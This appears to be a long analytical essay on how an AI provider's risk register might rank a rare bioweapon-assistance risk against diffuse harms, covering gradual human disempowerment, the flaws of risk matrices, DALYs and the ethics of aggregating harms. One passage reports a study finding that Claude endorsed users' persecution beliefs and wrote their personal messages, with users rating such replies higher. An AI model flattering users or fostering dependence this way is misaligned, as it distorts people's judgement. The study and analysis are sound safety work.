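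The yearly loss never came near the limit. It halved because the group shrank, so a manager comparing one year with the next would see steady improvement. A limit of 5% a year would not help either, since the loss is always 4%. Either limit would work only if it applied to the number of people left.

How soon a real society might reach such a point depends on rates that nobody knows well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions eroding at 8% a year and tests rates from 3% to 15%. The invented country reaches that point in year 23 at 3% and in year 5 at 15%. The 8% comes partly from studies of knowledge lost through outsourcing, at 5% to 15%, and partly from a study of people relying on AI, who lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month. A loss of 10% a month is about 72% a year, so the rates in these sources differ widely. The calculation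 is a good reason to measure the stock, but it can't predict when a real society would reach that point.

### What the register would have to record

For entry D, the provider could add four fields to the row.

| Field | A possible entry for manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| Trend | How well regular users make a set of everyday decisions without the chatbot, compared with the year of launch |
| Trigger level | The score at which the provider must change the product, whatever this year's loss |
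| Links | Raises the harm in entry A if users stop judging public health advice for themselves |
| Reversibility | Whether users regain the ability after some months away, and who would help them |

Comparing with the launch year matters because comparing with last year would reset the baseline each time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index with a fixed starting point. Roughly, the index takes the value a person could have secured alone at the start and subtracts the expected value of how the person later behaves while receiving advice, with both judged by the person's original goals. A user whom the chatbot has made content to be dependent would therefore still count as worse off.

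Kulveit and colleagues suggest trends that a government could track, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These trends measure influence only indirectly. A law can be complicated for good reasons, and it is hard to tell whether AI is helping people or replacing them, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question.

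The trigger level has to be high enough to leave time to act. In the invented country, if a rescue programme takes five years to work, the government must start it by the time 5,000 ÷ 0.96⁵, or about 6,130, people are left. If experts can only place the point of no return between 4,000 and 6,000, the cautious trigger is 6,000 ÷ 0.96⁵, or about 7,360. The number of people would fall below that in year 8, nine years before the crossing shown in the table.

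Governments already take some account of links between risks. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, told Parliament that reviews of Britain's register of acute risks consider slower trends that could change an acute risk's likelihood or impact. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, the UN's disaster-risk office has gone further and listed hazards by their "escalation potential", meaning their capacity to set off global cascades when they meet particular weaknesses. For AI, Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and share their data, so that someone could see several moderate problems converging. She would keep central control for the most advanced systems.

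Tracing how everyday harms could lead to catastrophe also shows where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps one gradual path in which capable AI is widely adopted, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the work would be downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. A provider can't do most of that work by changing its model, but it could at least record who would have to do it.

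The reversibility field is close to OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test, but the provider would have to keep checking whether the remedy still existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a strict version, in which survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI alone does not meet this test. In the invented country, 4,900 professionals might still be enough if the government paid for an emergency programme, so the 5,000 mark is a point of no return only for ordinary measures.

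### How much of the chain anyone has tested

Critics can fairly call these stories speculative. If a collapse needs six steps and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 1.6%. At 80% a step, it is about 26%, and nobody can defend 50% over 80% or the reverse. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but a lack of reasons against a hypothesis is not evidence for it. She leaves simulations and probability calculations to future work.

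Supporters of the accumulative view can reply that the biological attack in entry A is also a chain of guessed steps, and providers take it seriously. The comparison is fair, but providers can test at least some of the steps in entry A in a laboratory, and the accumulative view needs tests of its own.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested part of one link by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a privacy-preserving method. They looked for "situational disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word.

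Such potential became more common over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of it. The ratings matter most for entry D, because a company that trains its models on what users like, or just watches its ratings, may increase dependence without anybody intending to. This is a small example of the local incentives in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The two papers share two authors.

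The study does not test most of the steps from everyday harms to catastrophe. It measures the potential for harm in conversations with one company's product, and it cannot show whether users suffered any lasting loss of their ability to decide for themselves. The rise over time might also reflect a change in who uses the chatbot or what they ask about. Even if many users became dependent, that would not prove that governments or markets had stopped answering to people.

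### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas historically people have formed movements, fought over new technologies and sometimes refused them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. If he is right, a straight line like the one in the stock model is a poor forecast, because people would respond to a visible decline and change its rate.

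The criticism is a little too sweeping. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulating crisis uses a zigzag to represent partial recoveries, and one of her feedback loops starts with citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more. Kulveit and colleagues directly address why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, arguing that competition would displace those who resisted and that economic power would buy influence over politics and culture.

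Jedlička's argument is not entirely reassuring, because he also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money. A register owner who accepts his view should expect sudden reversals in the trend, in either direction, and review it more often.

### Deciding which harms qualify

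The accumulative view also makes it easy to inflate a risk. Someone who wants more money to reduce biased hiring (entry C) could claim that unfair rejections erode trust in employers, that distrust weakens democracy, and that a weak democracy will not survive the next crisis. With enough steps, almost any complaint can be labeled an existential risk, and the label no longer helps set priorities. Kasirzadeh restricts her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and accepts that some social risks have no existential implications, but she leaves others to set the threshold.

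*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines accumulative risks more narrowly. It lists the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, values becoming locked in, and "enfeeblement", in which people grow dependent on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. It classifies algorithmic bias in hiring as an individual or local risk. Entry D plausibly belongs on this list, but entries B and C would need further argument.

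A register could require that argument in writing. Anyone who wants to record an everyday harm as accumulative would have to name the stock that is shrinking, show a measured decline, and explain why the stock would not recover once the harm stopped. Entry C would probably fail this test today, because the provider can correct its software and repay the applicants, and nobody has identified a level of distrust in hiring beyond which trust cannot return. It would stay on the register as a serious harm valued at $1 billion a year. The register could list Entry D provisionally, with funding to measure the trend and no claim yet about catastrophe.

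### Whether slow harm leaves time

A biological attack may come without warning, while a slow decline gives years of warning. That is a good reason to spend more on safeguards against entry A now and to start with measurement for entry D. In the invented country, a government that acted in year 8 would still have nine years.

But the extra time helps only if someone is measuring the right quantity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over military systems might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. It suggests methods similar to those of long-term studies, which follow the same subjects over many years. Such studies need an early baseline, which a government cannot collect if it starts measuring in year 15.

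The argument from time is also stronger for some losses than for others. If doctors lose a skill, a functioning government can pay to retrain them, even late and at great expense. But citizens who lose their influence over the government also lose some of their ability to demand a correction.

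## Can a risk matrix rank the two kinds together?

Many organisations sort their registers with a *risk matrix*, a grid that assigns each risk a priority based on its likelihood band and its severity band. Users can choose bands without estimating an exact probability or monetary value for each harm. This suits an AI register, where some entries rest on guesses and others on counts. But a matrix is least reliable when it combines rare, extreme risks with common, mild ones, and an AI register has to include both.

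### From two bands to one score

A common version of the risk matrix has five bands for likelihood and five for severity. The assessor rates the risk from 1 to 5 on each scale, then multiplies the two numbers to get a score between 1 and 25. In this example, scores of 15 or more are red (treat now), scores of 5 to 14 are yellow (monitor, and reduce if possible) and lower scores are green (accept).

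The provider can use the five severity levels from the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, which run from negligible harm to more than a million deaths or $100 billion. The survey had no likelihood bands, so the example uses invented annual probabilities: under 1%, 1 to 10%, 10 to 50%, 50 to 90%, and over 90%.

| Entry | Likelihood | Severity of the year's total | Score | Severity of one case | Score |
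|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Wrong health advice | 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| C. Biased hiring screening | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| D. Manipulative replies | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

All four entries have an expected cost of $1 billion, but B and C score four times as high as A when the provider counts the year's total. Entry D scores only 10 because nobody dies. It would score 20, like B and C, if the provider first converted the lost healthy years into money at the example's prices.

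The gap between A and B arises because the two scales compress large differences by different amounts. The attack would kill 20,000 times as many people as a year of bad advice, which raises its severity score by one point. It is also 20,000 times less likely, which lowers its likelihood score by four points.

Small changes at the edge of a band can affect a score more than huge changes inside one. Entry B's 100 deaths only just reach level 4, so in a year with 99 deaths its score would fall from 20 to 15. But if the chance of a biological attack were 1 in 150 a year, entry A would average more than 13,000 deaths a year and still score 5. Many real matrices have this fault. Porter, Lato and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenges with use of risk matrices for geohazard risk management* that the lowest likelihood band often covers everything rarer than once in 100 years.

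### The pooling rule

The last columns of the table differ only in how much harm counts as one event. An assessor can change a score by changing this *pooling rule*, even if the facts stay the same. Suppose the 2 million rejected applicants in entry C were spread evenly across 2,000 employers in 20 countries. The loss is $500 per applicant (level 1, score 5), $500,000 per employer (level 2, score 10), $50 million per country (level 3, score 15), and $1 billion in total (level 4, score 20). An advocate for the applicants would choose to score the total, while a product manager might prefer to score each applicant separately.

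Bad health advice (entry B) is red and ranks above the biological attack when the provider scores its yearly total. If the provider instead enters one user's chance of dying as the likelihood, the score is only 1 × 3 = 3, so the entry is green and ranks below the attack.

Engineers who assess rockfall have the same problem. Porter and colleagues describe a road cutting where a rockfall of a particular size has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of killing someone in a year. They observe that the risk from one slope is vastly different from the risk from every slope along the road, and that companies often don't say which to plot. On one of their sample matrices, a death at the single cutting would be a moderate risk. If the road had 100 such cuttings, the chance of a death would be about 1 in 18 a year, which is a high risk on the same matrix.

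An ISO standard on assessment techniques recognizes this limit, stating that no set number of low risks can count as equal to a medium one (quoted in Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). This may be a nuisance in a factory's register, but it is a much worse problem for diffuse harms, which are a concern only because of the number of cases.

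Some severity scales pool harms across people, though few users would notice. Vatanpour and colleagues reproduce criteria from Britain's National Health Service in which the top severity level includes both an incident leading to death and one that "impacts on a large number of patients". On that scale, one death and a minor problem for 2 million people could both score 5. Entries B and D would then score 25, and entry A would stay at 5.

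### Why the order can be worse than chance

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example, less than 10%. A five-by-five grid that multiplies likelihood by severity has 25 cells but only 14 different scores, so many unequal risks get the same score.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the 10-pound leak counts as more severe, so it rates high and the small leak rates medium. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.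 Here the matrix favours the rarer, larger event, while the matrix for the four entries favours the frequent harms. The direction of the error depends on whether the frequency scale or the severity scale compresses its values more.

Such mistakes become systematic when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse risks tend to be rarer. Cox showed this with a matrix that has only two likelihood bands and two severity bands. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between bands at 0.5. A risk is rated high if both quantities are above the boundary, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose also that every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, a simple version of the relationship he used.

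| Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

On this line, every medium risk has a product of at most 0.125, and every low risk has one of at least 0.125. Whenever two of these risks get different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

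Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many registers, because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. A register of tail risks and diffuse harms has this correlation almost by definition. Few people record a risk that is both rare and trivial, and a provider would quickly try to remove one that was both frequent and deadly. According to a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox thought that matrices could be very useful where likelihood and severity rise together, but that negative correlation might be common in practice.

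If the chance of a biological attack in the example doubles to 1 in 10,000, entry A averages 200 deaths a year, twice the yearly harm of any other entry, but its score is still 5. The matrix ranks it last even though it has the highest yearly total, so all three comparisons with the other entries are wrong.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains Cox's three conditions for colouring a matrix so that it avoids the worst errors. Every red cell must contain greater risks than every green cell. A small rise in likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size must have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. A matrix that meets all three conditions has only green cells in its lowest likelihood band and its lowest severity band.

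This result is awkward for an AI register. Entry A would be green however many people the attack killed, because its likelihood is in the lowest band. Entries C and D, scored per person, would be green however many people they reached. This happens because the lowest band extends to zero. A red cell for unlikely catastrophes would include an attack with a 1 in a trillion chance, which has a smaller expected harm than many of the risks in green cells.

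### Numbers that are only labels

Another weakness of the scores is that the numbers 1 to 5 on each axis are ranks, like places in a race, which show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but that multiplying them seems reasonable once the words have numbers. He lists several numbering systems in use, and the choice affects the scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, entry A would score 0 × 4 = 0, the same as a risk that could never happen.

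Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how the oil and gas industry uses these scores. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their review of 30 technical papers that promoted and demonstrated matrices. A higher number meant a greater risk in 25 of the papers and a smaller risk in the other five. This choice can change the order in which a matrix ranks risks, although it shouldn't.

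Suppose the provider adds an entry with middling likelihood and severity, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. If 5 is the worst band, the new entry ranks above entry A, the biological attack, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. If the numbering is reversed, so that 1 is the worst band and the lowest score ranks first, the new entry still scores 9 and entry A scores 5 × 1 = 5, so entry A ranks above it. Entries at the corners of the grid, which include tail risks and diffuse harms, are the most prone to this reversal.

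Thomas and his colleagues also varied the width of the bands. In nearly every arrangement they tried, a small change in the ranges could produce a large change in priorities. One scale they discussed had a top band for losses above $20 million, so a loss of just over $20 million counted the same as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that small changes to the severity anchors in their own survey could move some risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe.

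### What matrices are good for

Supporters rarely claim that risk matrices measure risk precisely. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) values them because a group in a workshop can get results quickly and see them in one picture. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. In a later discussion, he complains that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements inside each one, but he did not call for abolishing them.

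A workshop could be useful for the four entries even if its scores were worthless. When a lawyer scores biased hiring at 5 and an engineer scores it at 20, they discover by arguing about it that they were counting different things. An analyst working alone might never notice this. The provider loses that benefit if somebody copies the final score into the register without the reasons.

Vatanpour and colleagues used real data to test how much damage Cox's problem does. They placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a matrix, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had the troublesome negative correlation, at −0.81. The matrix, whose bands each covered a factor of ten, still did fairly well. Every infection rated medium had a greater calculated risk than every infection rated low. The researchers found a reversal only after they generated extra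 data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

The test is small, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements. The low band also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The result most relevant to AI is that the matrix rated HIV low, because it was so rare among donors, but gave a medium rating to Epstein-Barr virus, which is common and usually mild. This ordering depends on treating HIV as only 1,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr, and people who give more weight to the worst outcomes would reject it. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

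### Logarithmic bands

The blood study suggests fixing the matrix by making every band the same multiple of the one below. The provider can number each band by its power of ten, so that 100 events a year is band 2 and a harm of $10 million is band 7. It should then add the frequency and severity scores, because adding powers of ten is the same as multiplying the original numbers. It should also count events per year instead of the chance of at least one, because 100 deaths a year and 100,000 deaths a year would both be rated "certain".

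| Entry, scored case by case | Events a year | Harm per event | Frequency band | Severity band | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | 0.00005 | $20 trillion | −5 | 13 | 8 |
| B. Wrong health advice | 100 | $10 million | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| C. Biased hiring screening | 2 million | $500 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| D. Manipulative replies | 2 million | $500 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The four entries are now within one point of each other, and that difference comes only from rounding. The pooling rule also matters much less, because pooling moves harm from one axis to the other while barely changing the sum. If the provider scores entry C's total for the year, it has one event a year (band 0) that costs $1 billion (band 9), and the sum is 9 instead of 8.

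Two risks with the same sum can still differ in expected cost by a factor of nearly 100, because each band spans a factor of up to ten. The sum can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If the chance of a biological attack rose to 0.00009 a year, entry A would have an expected cost of $1.8 billion a year but a sum of 8, one point below entry B, whose expected cost is $1 billion.

The grid is also no longer quick or easy to read, because it needs 12 bands each way, or 144 cells, to hold these four entries. With only five bands each way, each band would cover a factor of about 250, and two risks in the same cell could differ by a factor of about 60,000. The table also depends on putting a price on a death and on a healthy year, which the original matrix seemed to avoid.

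A provider that can place every risk in the right factor of ten could multiply its rough figures and skip the matrix. The bands have the advantage of not looking more exact than they are, but a single cell doesn't show how unsure the assessor was. If experts put the chance of the attack anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year, entry A's sum could be 7, 8 or 9.

### A written rule and a veto

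The provider could easily write down the pooling rule that each row covers one cause it could remove with one fix, and that severity is all the harm from that cause in a year. Two assessors would then be much more likely to reach the same score. The rule would not be neutral, though, because it gives entry C its highest score on the five-by-five grid and fixes the period at a year. Over 20 years, the $20 billion that applicants lose would fall into the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion in the survey's severity scale, so entry C would have no score.

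Many people would also want every cell at the top severity level to be red, whatever its likelihood. This would move entry A from yellow to red. Giving more weight to severity would have the same effect only if the weight were extreme. If the provider squares the severity score, A scores 25 while B and C each score 80. A does not overtake them until the provider raises severity to the eighth power.

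The veto breaks Cox's conditions because it puts red cells in the lowest likelihood band. Supporters can answer that they meant the veto as a limit, not a ranking by expected harm, and that it belongs with the separate limits some people want in a single register. But without a minimum probability, the red row would fill up with every imaginable way a million people could die. The provider would have to choose a cut-off, such as 1 in 200 million a year, and estimate whether entry A is above it, although the matrix was attractive because it seemed to make that estimate unnecessary.

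### The advice to AI developers

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across most tasks. They think a matrix would let a company compare catastrophic AI risks with its other risks, including financial and reputational ones.

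One existing AI matrix defined "catastrophic" so broadly that it included a single death, which would put one victim of bad health advice at the same level as 2 million victims of an epidemic. Koessler and Schuett suggested adding a "global" level above "catastrophic". They also suggested weighting consequence more heavily than likelihood, so that a global risk of middling likelihood would still get top priority.

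Their most original suggestion for risks like entry A is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how weak the defences are. The provider could then rate its filters, which it can test, instead of guessing how often people will attempt attacks. But a provider with weak filters would get the same rating whether ten people or ten thousand wanted to misuse its model. Vulnerability also has no clear meaning for entry C, where the harm is already happening, so the two kinds of risk would no longer share an axis.

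Koessler and Schuett recognized the pooling problem, warning that a more detailed description produces more risks, each with a lower rating, and that comparisons are valid only if the level of detail is consistent. Their paper was mainly about catastrophic risks, and they did not explain how to describe one attack and 2 million rejected job applications at the same level of detail.

Three years later, Bengio and colleagues list risk matrices among many methods for analysing AI risk, including audits, model tests and the Delphi method. They note that some developers include basic matrices in their published safety frameworks. Because their report makes no policy recommendations, they neither recommend matrices nor warn against them. They add that not all the methods will suit every developer. A provider therefore could not cite the report as approval for copying a competitor's matrix.

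Other specialists would keep the bands for likelihood and severity but drop the score. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. The engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core and estimate how likely each one is. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity in rough bands such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Their workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Because the bands stand for real quantities, assessors can add them up, which ISO's standard rules out for the cells of an ordinary matrix.

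Krisper goes further and would abandon matrices. An analyst would instead estimate a plausible range for each quantity, simulate many possible years and draw a curve of the chance that losses exceed any given amount. For the four entries, the curve would show losses of about $3 billion in almost every year and a 1 in 20,000 chance of losses above $10 trillion. Managers could see both kinds of risk without first turning them into one score, although they would still have to decide which part of the curve to work on.

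Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Engineers can often combine the known failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a model may fail in ways its designers never listed. If the provider splits entry A into five steps and places each in a band that covers a factor of ten, the final estimate could be uncertain by a factor of up to 100,000, although independent errors would partly cancel. The provider would at least have a written guess for each step, and a biologist who disagreed with one could change it and recalculate.

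## Is there a common unit of harm?

The provider could place all four entries on the logarithmic grid only because it had already valued a death at $10 million and a healthy year at $250,000. Without those values, the register would list deaths, lost wages and unhappy users with no way to add them up. Organisations mostly measure harm in deaths, healthy years, money or levels on a severity scale.

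| Unit | A. Biological attack | B. Wrong health advice | C. Biased hiring | D. Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected DALYs | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Expected cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Severity level of the year's total, 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The last row uses the levels from the Delphi survey and ignores likelihood, which the other three rows include.

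### Deaths and healthy years

Death is the easiest harm to agree on. When annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified about 100 AI incidents, they identified death more consistently than any other harm (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). But a register that counted only deaths would score disabling injuries, biased hiring and manipulation at zero. It would also treat the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as the same loss.

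The DALY fixes some of this by adding illness to early death:

DALYs = years of life lost + (number of cases × disability weight × years the condition lasts)

A disability weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of these weights, estimated them from surveys of about 60,000 people. Most of the questions described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier.

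Counting the healthy years lost can separate the two entries that cause deaths. The example assumes that each victim loses 40 healthy years. If the people who die from wrong health advice (entry B) are mostly old and ill, and would have lived another ten years on average, the entry falls from 4,000 DALYs to 1,000. An epidemic that killed people of all ages would have a higher figure. Whether that difference should matter is a political question as well as a medical one. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than other lives, but stopped after a public outcry.

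Entry D shows how fragile DALY estimates are for mild harms. Each affected user loses 0.002 of a healthy year. The Global Burden of Disease study gives mild anxiety a weight of 0.03, so the loss equals 0.002 ÷ 0.03 = 0.067 years, or about 24 days of mild anxiety. No provider could measure that duration precisely, yet entry D costs $500 million and ranks last if the anxiety lasts 12 days, and costs $2 billion and ranks first if it lasts 49.

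The weight is just as uncertain. The study's range for mild anxiety runs from about 0.018 to 0.046, which puts the cost of 24 days of it for 2 million users between $600 million and $1.5 billion. If a clinician called the same users moderately anxious, the weight would be about 0.13 and the cost over $4 billion. Weights can also change a lot between editions of the study, as when the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2.

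Entry D might not count under the study's own rules. The study counts people who meet the diagnostic criteria for a disorder, and generalised anxiety disorder requires about six months of symptoms. The DALY has no weight for poor judgement, so a user who depended on a chatbot but felt content would also score zero, even though that user may have lost more than an anxious one.

Biased hiring (entry C) has the opposite problem, because the example counts only its financial cost. If each rejected applicant also spent a week mildly anxious, the entry would gain about 1,150 DALYs, worth almost $290 million. Including or omitting that week affects the ranking as much as most technical choices do.

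### What the price of a life measures

The value of a statistical life comes from the prices people put on small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Together they accept $10 million for one expected death, but none of them has agreed to certain death for that amount.

The same reasoning gives the cost of the biological attack (entry A). Each of the world's 8 billion people faces a 1 in 80 million chance of dying in it each year, and at $10 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth 12.5 cents per person. Across 8 billion people, that comes to $1 billion a year. The calculation assumes that people would pay the same to avoid a given risk of dying alone as to avoid an equal risk of dying along with 2 million others, which is not true of people averse to catastrophe.

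A register that measures harm in money can include lost wages, but their rank depends on the value assigned to a life. The US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million per death, while British officials use roughly £2 million. At $13 million, entries A, B and D each cost $1.3 billion and biased hiring ranks last. At $3 million, which is closer to the British figure, they each cost $300 million and biased hiring ranks first, with more than three times the cost of any other entry.

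Measuring harm in dollars gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. A loss of $500 may be a nuisance to an engineer but a month's food for a cleaner, and the cleaner is probably more likely to face automated screening. An analyst can give more weight to poorer people's losses, but then has to choose the weights.

### Ladders with many columns

A severity ladder rates harms without putting an explicit price on them. Its designers select several kinds of harm, describe what each would look like at every level, and ask assessors to choose the description that fits. An assessor who cannot put a dollar value on a broken arm may still be able to say whether it is minor or severe.

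MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It uses 13 kinds of harm and five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the kinds come from CSET's work. The three added for the tracker are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can know), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Entry D therefore fits more naturally here than in the Delphi survey.

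Each new column requires the designers to make more judgments about equivalence, such as how much distress should get the same rating as a given number of deaths. Saeri and colleagues already doubted whether the ten columns in their survey were equivalent. A ladder also doesn't determine how to combine columns. If the provider takes each entry's worst column, an entry rated 3 in five columns ranks below an entry rated 4 in one. If it adds the columns, the order may reverse.

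A language model assigns the tracker's ratings. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not been published. A more basic limit for an AI register is that the tracker rates incidents one at a time. MIT warns that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Even if a hundred deaths from bad health advice were all reported, they would appear as a hundred separate reports.

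### The wrong that lost wages leave out

If every job a rejected applicant loses in entry C goes to somebody else at the same pay, the rejected applicants lose $1 billion and the people hired in their place gain $1 billion, so the net loss is close to zero. The register shows a loss of $1 billion only because it leaves out the gains.

Most people would still object to the software, so their objection cannot be only about the total. They would also object if different people lost the money. If the software rejected the same number of good applicants at random, their wages would fall by the same amount, but it would not have discriminated by sex or ethnic origin. The entry in the money column would therefore be the same for a careless tool as for a discriminatory one.

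Hoffmann and Frase describe a case that involved both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a system to predict child benefit fraud, wrongly accused thousands of families, and pushed many into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families. Repaying the families would deal with the debts, which Hoffmann and Frase class as tangible harm, but would not by itself undo the unequal treatment, which they record separately as intangible harm.

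Some philosophers exclude rights from the sum. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are *side constraints*, limits on what a person may do to others in pursuing any goal, however good. On this view, preventing more deaths elsewhere would not justify the provider in selling discriminatory software. The register could still record how many people the software affects, but that number would not decide whether the provider has to stop selling it.

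Such a constraint applies most clearly to what the provider does itself. In entry C the provider's own product treats applicants unfairly, while in entry A a criminal misuses the product. Someone who treats rights as constraints may therefore think that the provider must fix the hiring software even though the attack would do far more damage. Critics find this hard to accept when many lives are at stake. If fixing the software took up the only staff who could stop an attack about to kill 2 million people, almost everyone would let the software wait. Many defenders of rights agree and allow exceptions to prevent a disaster, but then they have to say how large the disaster must be, which means comparing the two harms again.

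Supporters of such constraints must also define a violation, since any screening software will make some errors and its error rates will rarely be exactly equal across groups. They can apply the absolute ban only to software that uses ethnic origin as a reason for rejection. The provider would then set a numerical limit on the remaining differences in error rates.

### Whether many small losses can outweigh a death

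At the example's prices, one death equals 20,000 people losing $500 each, or 20,000 people having 24 days of mild anxiety each. A provider that accepts those prices should let one person die if that would spare 21,000 others 24 days of mild anxiety. Many people think it should not, however many others would be spared, and philosophers have argued about this for decades.

Alastair Norcross defends full *aggregation*, the view that small harms always add up. In a 1997 paper he argued that preventing enough mild headaches could be worth more than saving a life. For example, he notes that a lower speed limit on motorways would save lives, yet most people think it is acceptable to keep the higher one because it saves many drivers a little time.

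His opponents can reply that drivers who enjoy the faster road also run the risk, so each driver's benefit is weighed against that same driver's risk. This reply works fairly well for entry B, since users of the health advice benefit from the good answers. It fails for entry A, which would kill people who never used the product.

An argument for aggregation that is harder to answer proceeds in small steps. It seems better to let one person die than to let a great many people lose both legs, and better to let those people lose both legs than to let a far larger number lose one leg. If each step is right, and if "better" carries over from step to step, then enough steps lead to the conclusion that some enormous number of headaches is worse than one death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a step or deny that "better" carries over.

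T. M. Scanlon rejects the idea that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a severe harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must do it however many people are watching, because he compares complaints one person at a time, and no single viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's.

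Scanlon's method ranks entries A and B above C and D when it is applied to the harm people end up with. A person who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses $500, even if the software rejected 2 billion applicants. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break ties between equally serious complaints, and he leaves open whether many harms nearly as bad as death could together outweigh a death.

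The order changes if people compare the risks they faced before anyone knew who would be harmed. This is a version of the view that the philosopher Johann Frick defended in 2015. Each person's risk from the attack is worth 12.5 cents a year, and each user's risk from bad health advice is worth $10. A member of the group that the hiring software disfavours can expect to lose up to $500. Biased hiring therefore ranks first and the attack last. The result also depends on how narrowly the provider describes the people at risk. If all of entry B's deaths fell on 250,000 seriously ill users, each would face a risk worth $4,000, and bad health advice would rank first.

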